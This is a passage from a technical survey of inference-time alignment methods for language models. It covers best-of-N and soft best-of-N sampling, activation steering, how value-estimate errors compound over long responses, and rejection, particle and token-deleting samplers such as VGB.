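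*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the asymptotic result to sources with memory, where each token may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward is a sum of local terms. The tilted distribution follows the same linear desirability equation as Todorov's controllers, on a finite set of recurring states. In a long response, the steered transition probabilities settle to fixed values except near the end. The divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution again goes to zero.

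A sum of local terms can represent a penalty on repetition, but it can't represent whether a long argument reaches the right answer. The result also holds only if N grows exponentially with length, as before.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that, for a single continuous output, the best-of-N and tilted distributions are identical when the gap between a response's reward and the maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean (N − 1) · beta. The best-of-N factor u^(N−1) then equals the tilt, exp(−gap/beta). With a uniform distribution over d discrete outputs and the corresponding rewards, the divergence between the two distributions is small and shrinks as 1/d².

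Results for finite N and general rewards are weaker. Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution for rewards between −M and M, but when N is at least 3, this bound is never smaller than the bound of 2M/beta that already follows from the regret identity.

### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) proposes a small change that makes best-of-N converge to the tilted distribution as N grows. The method draws N responses and returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/beta), instead of always returning the best. N determines how closely the output distribution matches the tilted one, and beta sets the steering strength. As beta approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

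For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

KL(tilted ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ sinh²(1/(2 · beta))/N

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. At beta = 1, 28 draws are enough to bring the bound down to 0.01 nats. At beta = 0.1, it takes about 550,000.

The divergence can fall faster than the 1/N rate that the paper calls sharp. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and beta = 1, the divergence is 0.030 nats at N = 2 and 0.007 at N = 4, so doubling N cuts it by more than a factor of four.

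Soft best-of-N can only return a response it has drawn. In the lamp example at beta = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives "Try the fuse" a probability of 72%, but a set of 64 draws includes it only 47% of the time.

The divergence of soft best-of-N from the reference model is easier to control. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every N, soft best-of-N is at least as close to the reference model as the tilted distribution with the same beta is. They also give an upper bound that a developer can estimate from samples. For each set of N draws, the developer computes ln N minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, which is zero when all the candidates are equally likely to be chosen and ln N when one is certain to be. The average over many sets is at least the divergence of soft best-of-N, and it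 exceeds that of the tilted distribution by at most ln 2. This estimate requires neither Z nor a limit on the rewards.

Soft best-of-N can stay close to the reference model and still approximate the target poorly. With N = 1, for example, its divergence from the reference model is zero because it does no steering.

### Divergence per token and per response

A decoder that works token by token controls each next-token distribution, while the frontier concerns whole responses. The chain rule, used earlier to turn the objective into Todorov's cost, connects them:

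KL(q ‖ p) = Σ over positions of the average, over prefixes written by q, of KL( q(· | prefix) ‖ p(· | prefix) )

The per-token KL divergences must be averaged over the steered model's prefixes, because the KL divergence for whole responses averages log ratios over steered responses. Suppose steering raises the probability of a particular first token from 1% to 90% and changes the second token's distribution only after that first token, with a divergence of 2 nats. The first change contributes 3.82 nats and the second contributes 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 nats, for a total of 5.62. Averaging over the reference model's prefixes would reduce the second contribution to 0.01 · 2 = 0.02 nats, because the reference model rarely writes that first token.

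Even with the same small cap on every token's divergence, the total can grow with the length of the response. A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 1 nat after 100 tokens and 10 nats after 1,000. An average log ratio of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, which matters most for outputs the reference model almost never produces.

An equal cap on every step also prevents the decoder from concentrating its divergence from the reference model where it helps most. Of the 0.33 nats in the lamp example at beta = 1, the first word uses 0.04 and the word after "Try" uses 0.29. A cap of 0.17 nats per step would rule out this policy, even though two such caps allow a total of 0.34 nats.

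By contrast, best-of-64 stays within 3.17 nats of the reference model for responses of any length, so its divergence per token shrinks as responses get longer. Verdun and colleagues find that when the reward is an average over independent tokens, tilting each token separately gives the same frontier as tilting the whole response, but best-of-N becomes inefficient on long blocks of tokens.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose rewards add up, and these rewards are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 64 whole responses gains about 23 units of reward, whereas choosing the best of 64 candidates at every token gains about 234. Both methods draw 6,400 tokens, but the second has a divergence of 317 nats instead of 3.17. It therefore gains ten times as much reward for a hundred times the divergence, as the square-root law predicts. Token-level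 selection reaches points on the same frontier that would require an impossible number of complete responses. When the reward isn't a sum of per-token rewards, a decoder needs a value function to select tokens this way.

### Steering activations with a restricted controller

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes before producing its output. The KL-regularized objective can stay the same, but the controller has fewer options.

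*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector u_t to the last hidden state at each position t. The model's final layer, a fixed matrix W, converts hidden states into logits, the scores that determine the next-token probabilities, so adding u_t changes the logits by W · u_t. This change is the same for every prefix of the same length, so at a given position, steering multiplies the odds between two given tokens by the same factor regardless of the preceding text. The exact next-token rule needs factors that depend on the prefix, so these vectors generally can't produce the tilted distribution.

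By the regret identity, maximizing the objective over the available vectors finds the reachable policy closest to the tilted distribution in KL(steered ‖ tilted).

Computing the KL penalty's gradient is difficult because each vector also changes which prefixes occur later. Entesari and colleagues replace the penalty with a quadratic one:

½ · Σ u_tᵀ · F_t · u_t, where F_t = average over reference prefixes of Wᵀ · (diag(π) − π · πᵀ) · W

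Here π is the reference model's vector of next-token probabilities, and F_t is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive those probabilities are to the hidden state. For a given prefix, the penalty is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its reference probability. Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty is zero.

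The method, MISVO, samples a batch of responses, scores them, adjusts the vectors to raise the reward and lower the penalty, and repeats. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a fixed response length, the gradient of their penalty matches that of the full KL divergence to first order in the size of the vectors.

The quadratic approximation can fail badly for large changes. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and steering raises its logit by 10, its probability becomes 0.96. The quadratic penalty is about 0.05 nats, but the true divergence is 6.4 nats.

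Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, comparing it with best-of-N and with AISP, which also optimizes vectors added to the last hidden state. Each method generated the same number of responses per prompt, 256 or 1,024 depending on the model, and was judged by its best one. On open-ended questions, MISVO had the highest reward for three of the four models, and AISP had the highest for Llama 3 8B. On programming problems, MISVO's programs passed more tests than the other methods' with two models (for example, 73.9% against 70.3% for best-of-N with the smallest) and tied with best-of-N on the third.

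They also measured divergence on 100 of the open-ended prompts with the smallest model.

| Method | Best reward found | Final divergence, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 nats |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162 nats |
| AISP | 9.28 | 304 nats |
| Steering with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120 nats |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 nats |

The Fisher penalty helps, since MISVO combines the highest reward with a much smaller divergence than most of the alternatives. But best-of-256 reached a reward of 8.89, and by the formula above, its divergence from the distribution it samples from is at most 4.5 nats.

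The divergences were measured on prefixes from the reference model, so they are not divergences between whole responses, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge. If the true divergence is near 47.5 nats, MISVO's final policy is far from the tilted distribution. The experiments used beta = 1, so a divergence of 47.5 nats would subtract 47.5 from the objective, much more than steering could plausibly add to the average reward. The rewards in the table are also for the best of 256 responses, so they overstate the steered policy's average reward. The results support MISVO as a way to search for good responses, but they don't show that it is on the frontier.

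Other control methods limit how much the activations change. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents RE-Control, which trains a value function on hidden states and moves them a short way toward higher values during generation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (ICML 2026) approximates the model's layers as a linear system and uses a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller with a quadratic objective, to bring activations to chosen targets. It also bounds how far the activations can be from those targets.

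A quadratic cost of this kind agrees with a KL divergence in Kappen's theory, but not in a transformer, whose activations lack the noise that the theory relies on. Two activation changes of equal length can have very different effects on the output probabilities. The tilted optimum and the slope of beta units per nat therefore don't carry over directly to these methods, and a bound on an activation's distance from its target doesn't by itself limit the divergence of the text.

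## How value errors grow with length

The next-token rule samples exactly from the tilted distribution if the desirabilities are exact, but in practice a decoder only has estimates of them. Even when the reward is right, a small error in these estimates can ruin a long response, because the decoder repeats the error at every token. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with two examples that can be solved by hand.

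### A 10% error at every step

In the first example, the reference model picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every step, and a rule forbids responses that contain *c*. The target distribution is therefore uniform over strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. A prefix without *c* and with n tokens left has a desirability of (2/3)ⁿ, the reference model's probability of avoiding *c* until the end. The value estimate is exact, except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*.

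The decoder then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524 instead of 0.5, so its responses contain too many *a*'s. Checking the rewards would not reveal this error, because the decoder never writes *c* and every response therefore gets the full reward.

| Length in tokens | Average number of *a*'s, target and steered | Standard deviation of that number | Total variation distance | KL divergence from the target |
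|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 and 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 nats |
| 1,000 | 500 and 524 | 16 | 0.55 | 1.1 nats |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 | 11.3 nats |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At 10,000 tokens, about 1% of responses from the target contain at least 5,120 *a*'s, compared with about 99% from the steered model.

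The estimate is as accurate at the last token as at the first. The distance grows because the surplus of *a*'s is proportional to the length, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for an error of ε, the distance is at least a constant times ε · √length until it approaches its maximum of 1. A response 100 times as long therefore needs an estimate ten times as accurate. Such errors cannot make the distance grow faster than the square root of the length. If every estimate is within a factor κ of the true desirability, the distance is at most ½ · log κ · √length.

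The KL divergence grows in proportion to the length, by about 0.0011 nats per token here, and by the regret identity the loss in the KL-regularized objective also grows in proportion to the length. Rohatgi and colleagues derive this linear growth for a version of the example with a finite beta. For small errors, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Rohatgi and colleagues state instead that the loss is proportional to the size of the error, but their proof leaves out the negative terms of the KL divergence.

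The steered model almost never produces some good responses. At least half of the target's probability lies on responses with no more *a*'s than *b*'s. At 10,000 tokens, the steered model makes each of these at least 85,000 times less likely than the target does.

### An estimate that is one token late

In the second example, the tokens are 0 and 1, the reference model picks each with equal probability, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. Beta is one divided by the length, so the target picks 1 about 73% of the time. The estimate for each prefix is the true desirability of the prefix one token shorter. This estimate is never off by more than a factor of two.

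The estimate doesn't depend on the latest token, so it is now the same for both candidates, and the decoder leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged. The average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and the KL-regularized objective is 0.50 instead of 0.62. The estimate shows whether a token was good only after the decoder has chosen it, so only a sampler that can delete tokens could use that information.

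Trained networks can develop a similar lag. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the text consists of blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block shows whether the preceding bits contain an odd number of 1s, and a response passes only if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit decides the outcome, but estimating the value correctly at that point requires counting the 1s, which neural networks learn slowly in this form. After the last bit, the network can read the answer directly. In tests with eight blocks of five bits, the network learned the values after the last bit much sooner than those one bit earlier. Until the network learns the earlier values, the decoder chooses the decisive bit at random and gets all eight blocks right about once in 256 attempts.

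### Estimates whose errors do not accumulate

Exact desirabilities cancel along a response because of the martingale property, which estimates usually lack. Write N(prefix) for the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. If the estimates for finished responses are correct, then

steered(response) ∝ tilted(response) · product over its prefixes of estimate(prefix)/N(prefix)

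In the first example, every *a* contributes a factor of about 1.05 and every *b* a factor of about 0.95. The product for a long response contains thousands of these factors.

An estimate is consistent if it equals N at every prefix. All the factors are then 1, and the estimate is the exact value function of some other reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of token-by-token steering then has a bound that doesn't depend on length. For example, if a consistent estimate is within 10% of the true value at every prefix, including finished responses, the probability of any event is off by at most 4.8 percentage points.

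A developer can guarantee consistency by defining the values implicitly, through a second language model:

estimate(prefix + token) = estimate(prefix) · second model's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token

Steering with these values amounts to sampling from the second model. Learning values by regression, as in Controlled Decoding, doesn't guarantee that they are consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that implicit values guide individual tokens better than explicit ones. GenARM also builds its reward from a language model's token probabilities, but the exception doesn't cover it because its factors generally don't average to one under the reference model.

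The second model's probability for a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so small errors in them can produce large errors in the implied value of a finished response. Consistency does not make these values easier to learn, and the guarantee applies only if training keeps the value errors for finished responses small.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models on the same preference data. The implicit models were usually less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, but did about as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit models' reliance on particular tokens, so training that raises the reward of one response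 may leave the reward of a reworded version unchanged or even lower it.

In another of their experiments, an implicit reward model learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network once. It ranked correct cycles above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the language model behind it generated no correct cycles. Token-by-token steering with the corresponding implicit values would sample from that same language model, so high ranking accuracy doesn't imply good steering.

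### One-step errors can compound faster

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures accuracy by the Bellman error, which is how far the ratio of the estimate to N is from 1. If this error is at most ε at every prefix, the total variation distance from the target is at most 2 · length · ε. In the *a*/*b*/*c* example, ε is 0.05, so the bound exceeds 1 beyond ten tokens, although the actual distance at ten tokens is about 0.06.

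Value errors can still grow in proportion to length when the one-step errors along a response all have the same sign. Suppose two first tokens, A and B, should be equally likely. After A, every estimate is 0.1% higher than the average estimate one token later, and after B, every estimate is 0.1% lower. If the estimates for finished responses are correct, these errors compound backward into the estimated values of A and B. The decoder then picks A 55% of the time for responses of 100 tokens and 88% of the time for responses of 1,000.

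The square-root limit doesn't apply here because the estimates for A and B are far from their true desirabilities, even though each is close to the estimates one token later. Zhu and Lu also prove that with a fixed Bellman error, the worst-case running time of any accurate sampler grows exponentially with length. Avoiding this growth requires the Bellman error to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the length.

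### Which measures of accuracy are enough

Rohatgi and colleagues ask what conditions a value estimate must meet before any efficient sampler can use it reliably. Some of their conditions are enough for a sampler that can delete tokens, but not for ordinary token-by-token steering. In both of their examples, the value estimate meets the first two conditions below, but token-by-token steering still fails.

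| Condition on the estimate | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Within a fixed factor of the desirability at every prefix | Yes, if the sampler can delete tokens |
| Within a fixed factor on average, in both directions, over prefixes of the tilted distribution | Yes, if the sampler can delete tokens, but the guarantee is weaker |
| Absolute error at most a fixed fraction of Z at every prefix | Yes, if the developer knows Z and adds that fraction of Z to every estimate |
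| Within a fixed factor on average over the reference model's prefixes | No |
| Small absolute error in the desirability | No |
| Small mean squared error in the soft value | No |

The weaker guarantee in the second row ensures only that the sampler rarely gives far too little probability to a typical target response, so the regret may not be small.

A value estimate with a low average error over the reference model's text can still steer badly, because steering leads to prefixes that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose responses are 40 bits long, only those that begin with 20 zeros have any weight, and one hidden continuation of the zeros has half of the target's probability. An estimate that is exact for the first 20 bits but ignores the hidden continuation has an average error of about one in a million, because the reference model writes 20 zeros about that often. For some choice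 of the hidden continuation, any sampler that relies on this estimate produces that continuation at most once in a million attempts, instead of half the time.

A small absolute error is not enough for good steering, because the desirability of an early prefix can be tiny. If only one 40-bit string is acceptable, any prefix of up to 20 bits has a desirability of at most one in a million. Estimating zero for all of these prefixes gives a very small absolute error but no guidance for the first half of the response.

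The soft value is a logarithm, so its error measures ratios rather than absolute differences. Even so, a small mean squared error on both the reference model's text and the target's is not enough to guide the decoder. In the counterexample, the reference model almost never starts with 0. The target starts with 0 half the time and then nearly always follows a hidden string. After a 0, the estimate gives every prefix the value that is correct for prefixes of the hidden string. The reference model's text rarely contains these prefixes, and the target's text rarely leaves the hidden string, so both average errors are small. But the decoder has to find the hidden string, and the estimate does not distinguish it from any other.

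A value network's average test loss is therefore weak evidence that the network will steer well. The usual loss is the squared error on text from the reference model, so it averages over the wrong distribution and measures absolute rather than relative error. Suppose a prefix leads to a passing response 1% of the time and the network estimates 1.1%. The error adds only 0.000001 to the expected squared loss, while the randomness of the outcome contributes 0.0099. But this is the same 10% relative error that makes a 10,000-token response almost unrecognizable in the first example.

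More informative tests measure errors as ratios and include prefixes from steered text. A developer can also compare each estimate with N, the average estimate one token later. This requires only the estimates for possible next tokens and the reference model's probabilities, with no new rewards or completions. The comparison exposes the errors in both of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples. It cannot detect an estimate that is consistent with the wrong reward, and any sample of prefixes can miss those where the estimate fails.

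### Measurements with trained networks

Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the *a*/*b*/*c* task with trained value networks instead of an estimate designed to fail. They trained the networks on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 responses from the reference model and varied the length from 5 to 10 tokens. Token-by-token steering ended up further from the target than a sampler that could delete tokens, and the gap widened with length.

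Accumulated error is only one possible reason for the wider gap. Longer responses also made the values harder to learn, because the training data contained fewer successes. The reference model avoids *c* in about 13% of responses of length 5 but only 1.7% of those of length 10, so 500 training responses contain about 66 successes at length 5 and about 9 at length 10.

For larger models, much of the evidence comes from critics, the networks that predict expected reward during reinforcement learning. *TPPO* (2026) finds that critics trained with squared error fail to track how value changes from one token to the next in reasoning tasks. A critic can predict roughly how a response will turn out without identifying which token improved or harmed it. This is a serious weakness for steering, which depends on differences between the values of candidate tokens.

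*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that a critic's bias is strongly related to token position. Developers often start a critic from a reward model, which is trained to score text at the end marker and tends to score unfinished text lower. The resulting bias made models write shorter responses. The paper's remedy is to train the critic on text from a fixed policy until its predictions settle, before using it to improve the model.

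*VAPO* (2025) adds that the bias accumulates over long responses. Some training methods also discount the final reward by a constant factor per token, so almost none of it reaches the early tokens. With a factor of 0.95, less than 1% remains 100 tokens before the end, and the critic learns mostly from its own biased predictions.

A bias that depends only on position does less harm in decoding than in training, because renormalizing removes it. The end marker is an exception because it produces a finished response. A network that undervalues unfinished text would therefore make the decoder stop too early.

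Biases that affect some candidates' scores more than others' are more dangerous. For example, *CoLD* (2025) finds that process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, give longer steps higher scores regardless of the quality of their reasoning. A decoder that chooses steps by these scores would repeatedly favor longer steps, much as the decoder in the first example favors *a*.

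Language models can also get worse at detecting mistakes as solutions get longer. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), language models acting as critics found errors less reliably in solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than in those of 1,000 to 3,000. The accuracy of process reward models varied less with length but was lower overall. None of these studies measures how far a steered model's responses drift from the tilted distribution as they get longer, so they show plausible causes of accumulated error but not its size.

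To limit this growth, some decoders make fewer, larger decisions. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of token-level guidance to a "curse of horizon" and plans over longer segments, such as a sentence in translation. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers whole reasoning steps, and solutions in its tests average about 3 to 10 steps. If each decision had the same 10% error as in the first example, ten decisions would give a total variation distance of only about 0.06. But a value network may make larger errors on whole steps than on single tokens, and a decoder that samples a few candidate steps from the reference model can choose only among those.

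## Samplers that correct a wrong value estimate

A token-by-token decoder finalizes each token before the reward is known, so it can't correct errors caused by a bad value estimate. Other samplers use the exact reward of the finished response to correct these errors. They redraw the whole response, compare several partial responses, or delete tokens and resample them. All of them need more computation than token-by-token steering.

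### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling on whole responses, introduced earlier, uses no value estimates. It keeps a draw with probability exp((reward − r_max)/beta), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Zhao and colleagues point out that exact sampling requires a known upper bound on the density ratio, which here means knowing r_max. Guessing too high wastes draws, and at beta = 0.1 an error of one unit multiplies the number needed by about 22,000. A guess that is too low distorts the result, because the sampler treats all responses with rewards above it as equally good. A pass-or-fail target requires no guess, since the sampler keeps only the responses that pass.

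With the right r_max, the average number of draws equals the largest density ratio of any response. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) measured how often draws were accepted when steering a small story-writing model toward toxic stories. They kept each story with a probability equal to a classifier's toxicity score raised to a power. At power 1, they kept 0.99% of stories, with an average toxicity of 0.38. At power 10, the average rose to 0.91, but they kept 0.06%, or about one story in 1,700.

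A decoder with exact desirabilities can apply rejection to one token at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of draws then scales with the largest density ratio of a single token times the length. Suppose the reference model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and only a string of twenty 1s passes. Steering doubles the probability of each correct token, so the decoder needs two draws per token on average, or 40 in all. Rejection on whole responses needs an average of 2²⁰ draws, about a million.

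The per-token ratio can exceed the whole-response ratio, although Rohatgi and colleagues say it never does. In the lamp example at beta = 1, steering makes "the" 16.6 times as likely after "Try", but makes no whole reply more than 14.9 times as likely. This does little harm because it can happen only after prefixes that steering makes less common.

### Cheaper rejection at each step

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of candidates that rejection sampling draws at each step. Standard rejection sampling accepts a candidate with probability exp(v − B), where v is the estimated logarithm of its desirability and B is an upper bound on v for all prefixes. If most values lie far below B, the sampler rejects nearly every candidate. The paper replaces B with a learned baseline that depends on the current state.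 A candidate's value may exceed this baseline with a small probability δ, which the user sets. The sampler always accepts such a candidate, which still gives it too little weight, so a larger δ requires fewer draws but makes the sampling less accurate.

Limiting only how often values exceed the baseline could remove the steering. In the lamp example at beta = 1, a baseline with δ = 2% could be set without counting "the" after "Try". The sampler would then accept every token, leaving "the" at 1.1% instead of the correct 18%. The paper's error bound therefore relies on a stricter condition, a Chernoff bound, which also accounts for how far values exceed the baseline. Under this condition, the baseline after "Try" would be about 2.8 or higher, near the maximum value of 3, and "the" would appear at least 15% of the time.

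In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method steered about as strongly as best-of-N and rejection sampling, with a seventh as many model queries as best-of-N and less than a twelfth as many as rejection sampling. On LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of from left to right, it used 20% to 40% fewer queries than best-of-N.

These baselines don't correct value errors, because they approximate the policy that the estimates define. Madhow and colleagues separately bound the distance from that policy to the tilted distribution, using the mean squared error of v on the reference model's text. Their bound multiplies the square root of the summed errors by exp(2B)/2. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and beta is 0.1, B is 10 and this factor is about 240 million, so the bound is consistent with the earlier counterexample, in which a small mean squared error in the soft value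 gave no useful guidance under strong steering.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The NeSyFS planner is modeled on twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a parallel search. In Zhao and colleagues' version for language models, a learned estimate of desirability, ψ, determines which partial responses to copy. They call ψ a twist function and the partial responses particles. All K particles start at the prompt, where ψ is set to 1. Every step has three parts.

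1. Extend each particle with a token drawn from a proposal distribution q.
2. Give each particle the weight w = [p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] · [ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)].
3. Draw K particles from the current set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The third part, resampling, copies particles with high weights and drops many of those with low weights. At the last token, the sampler uses the exact exp(reward/beta) in place of ψ(prefix + token), then returns one finished response with probability proportional to its final weight.

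Along any response, each ψ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product of the weights is therefore p · exp(reward/beta)/q for the whole response, and the estimates cancel. The same weights give an estimate of the normalizing constant:

estimated Z = product over all steps of the average weight of the K particles

This estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, even if ψ is inaccurate.

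The proposal can be the reference model or the next-token rule with ψ in place of the true desirability. With the next-token rule, the weight before the last token becomes N(prefix)/ψ(prefix), where N is the average estimate one token later. This ratio is the inverse of the factor by which token-by-token steering distorts a response's probability, so the weights undo the distortion. If ψ is exact, all particles have equal weights.

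Zhao and colleagues tested the method on stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find exact samples. Weighting complete stories from the reference model, without resampling, generally found none that qualified. Resampling with a learned ψ eventually gave nearly exact samples. Using ψ in the proposal as well required orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

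### Too few particles

The returned response follows the tilted distribution only in the limit of infinitely many particles. With a single particle, the estimate of Z is still unbiased, but the response is just a draw from the proposal.

Suppose the reference model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target independently picks 1 at each position with probability 0.73. If the sampler proposes tokens from the reference model and weights them with exact desirabilities, 62% of the tokens are 1s with two particles and 71% with ten. The remaining error recurs at every position, so over 1,000 tokens, ten particles produce about 19 too few 1s, which is more than the target's standard deviation of 14. Errors can therefore accumulate with length when the number of particles is fixed.

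If the estimate ψ is too low for a good prefix, resampling may remove every copy of it, and later reweighting cannot restore it. Repeated copying also leaves the surviving particles with the same early tokens. Zhao and colleagues try to limit these problems by training ψ with a contrastive method, which raises ψ on prefixes of samples from the target and lowers it on prefixes of samples from the distribution that ψ currently defines. The loss is the KL divergence from the target to that distribution, which is large when the distribution gives too little probability to prefixes that are common in the target.

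They can also be used to check the sampler. The logarithm of the estimated Z is on average below log Z. Given one exact sample from the target, a modified run that always keeps this sample among its particles produces an estimate whose logarithm is on average above log Z. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the returned response's distribution and the target, so a small gap means the sampling is accurate. An exact sample is hard to get when good responses are rare.

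### Particle methods since 2025

Rare targets are hard to sample because, without resampling, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, a result cited in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the toxic-story task at power 10, Kim and colleagues measured this divergence at 7.97 nats, which corresponds to about 2,900 samples.

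To fix this, they retrain the base model on the sampler's own output, adjust the reward so that the target stays the same, and learn ψ again. One round lowered the divergence to 7.03 nats and a second to 7.02. The toxicity of the samples moved toward the target's, even with few particles. But retraining changes the model's weights, which steering at inference was meant to avoid.

Chan and colleagues use particles to sample from products of language models. GenARM forms such a product token by token, which generally differs from multiplying the models' probabilities for whole responses. They illustrate the difference by combining two prompts for GPT-2, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-level product gives too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared both products with GPT-2's probabilities for a single prompt asking for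 a favorite physicist and author. Across 200 completions, the correlation was 0.96 for the whole-response product and 0.09 for the token-level one. Their sampler approaches the whole-response product as the number of particles grows, and using more particles sometimes improved task results.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a partial response from sampled continuations instead of a learned ψ, and repairs poor duplicates by rewriting their last few blocks of text. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.8% of HumanEval programming problems and 78.4% of MATH500 problems, more than the same model solved after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. These results are weak evidence of how well the method samples from the tilted distribution, because it also sharpens the reference model, making its likely responses still likelier.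 The particle and repair stages also use different targets, so adding particles does not guarantee that the output converges to either.

### VGB, a sampler that deletes tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues noted in October 2025 that particle methods typically lack guarantees for a finite amount of computation. Their method, VGB, has such guarantees. It keeps one partial response and sometimes deletes its last token. VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling solutions to constraint problems.

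At each step, VGB does nothing with probability 1/2, a pause that the convergence proof needs. Otherwise it chooses a move with probability proportional to these weights:

| Move | Weight |
|---|---|
| Delete the last token | estimate(prefix) |
| Append a given token | p(token ∣ prefix) · estimate(prefix + token) |

An empty response has no token to delete, and a response of full length can only lose one. The weights for appending add up to N(prefix), so when VGB moves, it deletes with probability

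estimate(prefix) / (estimate(prefix) + N(prefix))

With exact desirabilities, this probability is one half. If the estimate is one token late, as in the earlier counterexample, VGB appends 0s and 1s equally often. It then deletes a 0 with probability 65% but a 1 with probability only 41%, so information that arrives late still influences the response.

Multiplying the weights by the reference model's probability of the current prefix shows why the finished responses have the right distribution. Appending a token then has the weight

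p(prefix) · p(token | prefix) · estimate(prefix + token)

and deleting the same token has the weight p(prefix + token) · estimate(prefix + token). These are equal. A random walk whose weights match in both directions visits each prefix, in the long run, in proportion to the sum of the weights of its moves. A finished response has only one move, deletion, with weight

p(response) · exp(reward/beta)

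if the final reward is exact. Among finished responses, the long-run frequencies are therefore those of the tilted distribution. Wrong estimates at unfinished prefixes change how often the walk visits those prefixes and how quickly it settles, but not the relative frequencies of finished responses.

If the sampler has only an estimate of exp(reward/beta) for finished responses, it uses that estimate instead of the exact value, and the error affects the output once instead of at every token. In the earlier *a*/*b*/*c* example, where the estimate is 10% too high after every *a*, the probability of *a* would rise to 52.4% at the last position and stay at 50% everywhere else.

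### How many steps VGB needs

Suppose the final reward is exact and every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true desirability. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk gets within a total variation distance of δ from the tilted distribution, among finished responses, after a number of steps proportional to

length² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The square of the length is natural for a walk that deletes about as often as it appends, since such a walk needs about n² moves to get n tokens from its start. Estimates that are off by a factor of two multiply the bound by 16.

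The walk may stop at an unfinished response. With exact desirabilities, it spends a fraction 1/(2 · length) of its time at finished responses, and the theorem guarantees at least 1/(8 · (1 + ε) · length). The sampler may therefore have to repeat the run about as many times as the response has tokens, so the total number of steps grows as the cube of the length. Making the walk pause longer at finished responses would reduce this to the square of the length. For 1,000 tokens, the square is still on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for token-by-token steering. Appending whole sentences instead of tokens shortens the walk, but a sentence can have a much larger density ratio than a token.

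A second theorem drops the exact final reward and requires only average accuracy. At every length, the ratio of estimate to true desirability and its inverse must both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from the tilted distribution. The number of steps then grows as length⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, and the guarantee concerns coverage instead of distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, a response drawn from the tilted distribution is at most

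48 · length · (1 + ε)²/δ

times less likely under VGB. For 100 tokens and ε = δ = 0.1, this factor is about 58,000. Such a guarantee is too weak to make the output resemble the target, but it does rule out the exponentially large gaps that token-by-token steering can produce. With a pass-or-fail reward that the developer can check, drawing a few times that many responses and keeping one that passes nearly matches the target's success rate.

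### Brackets and code

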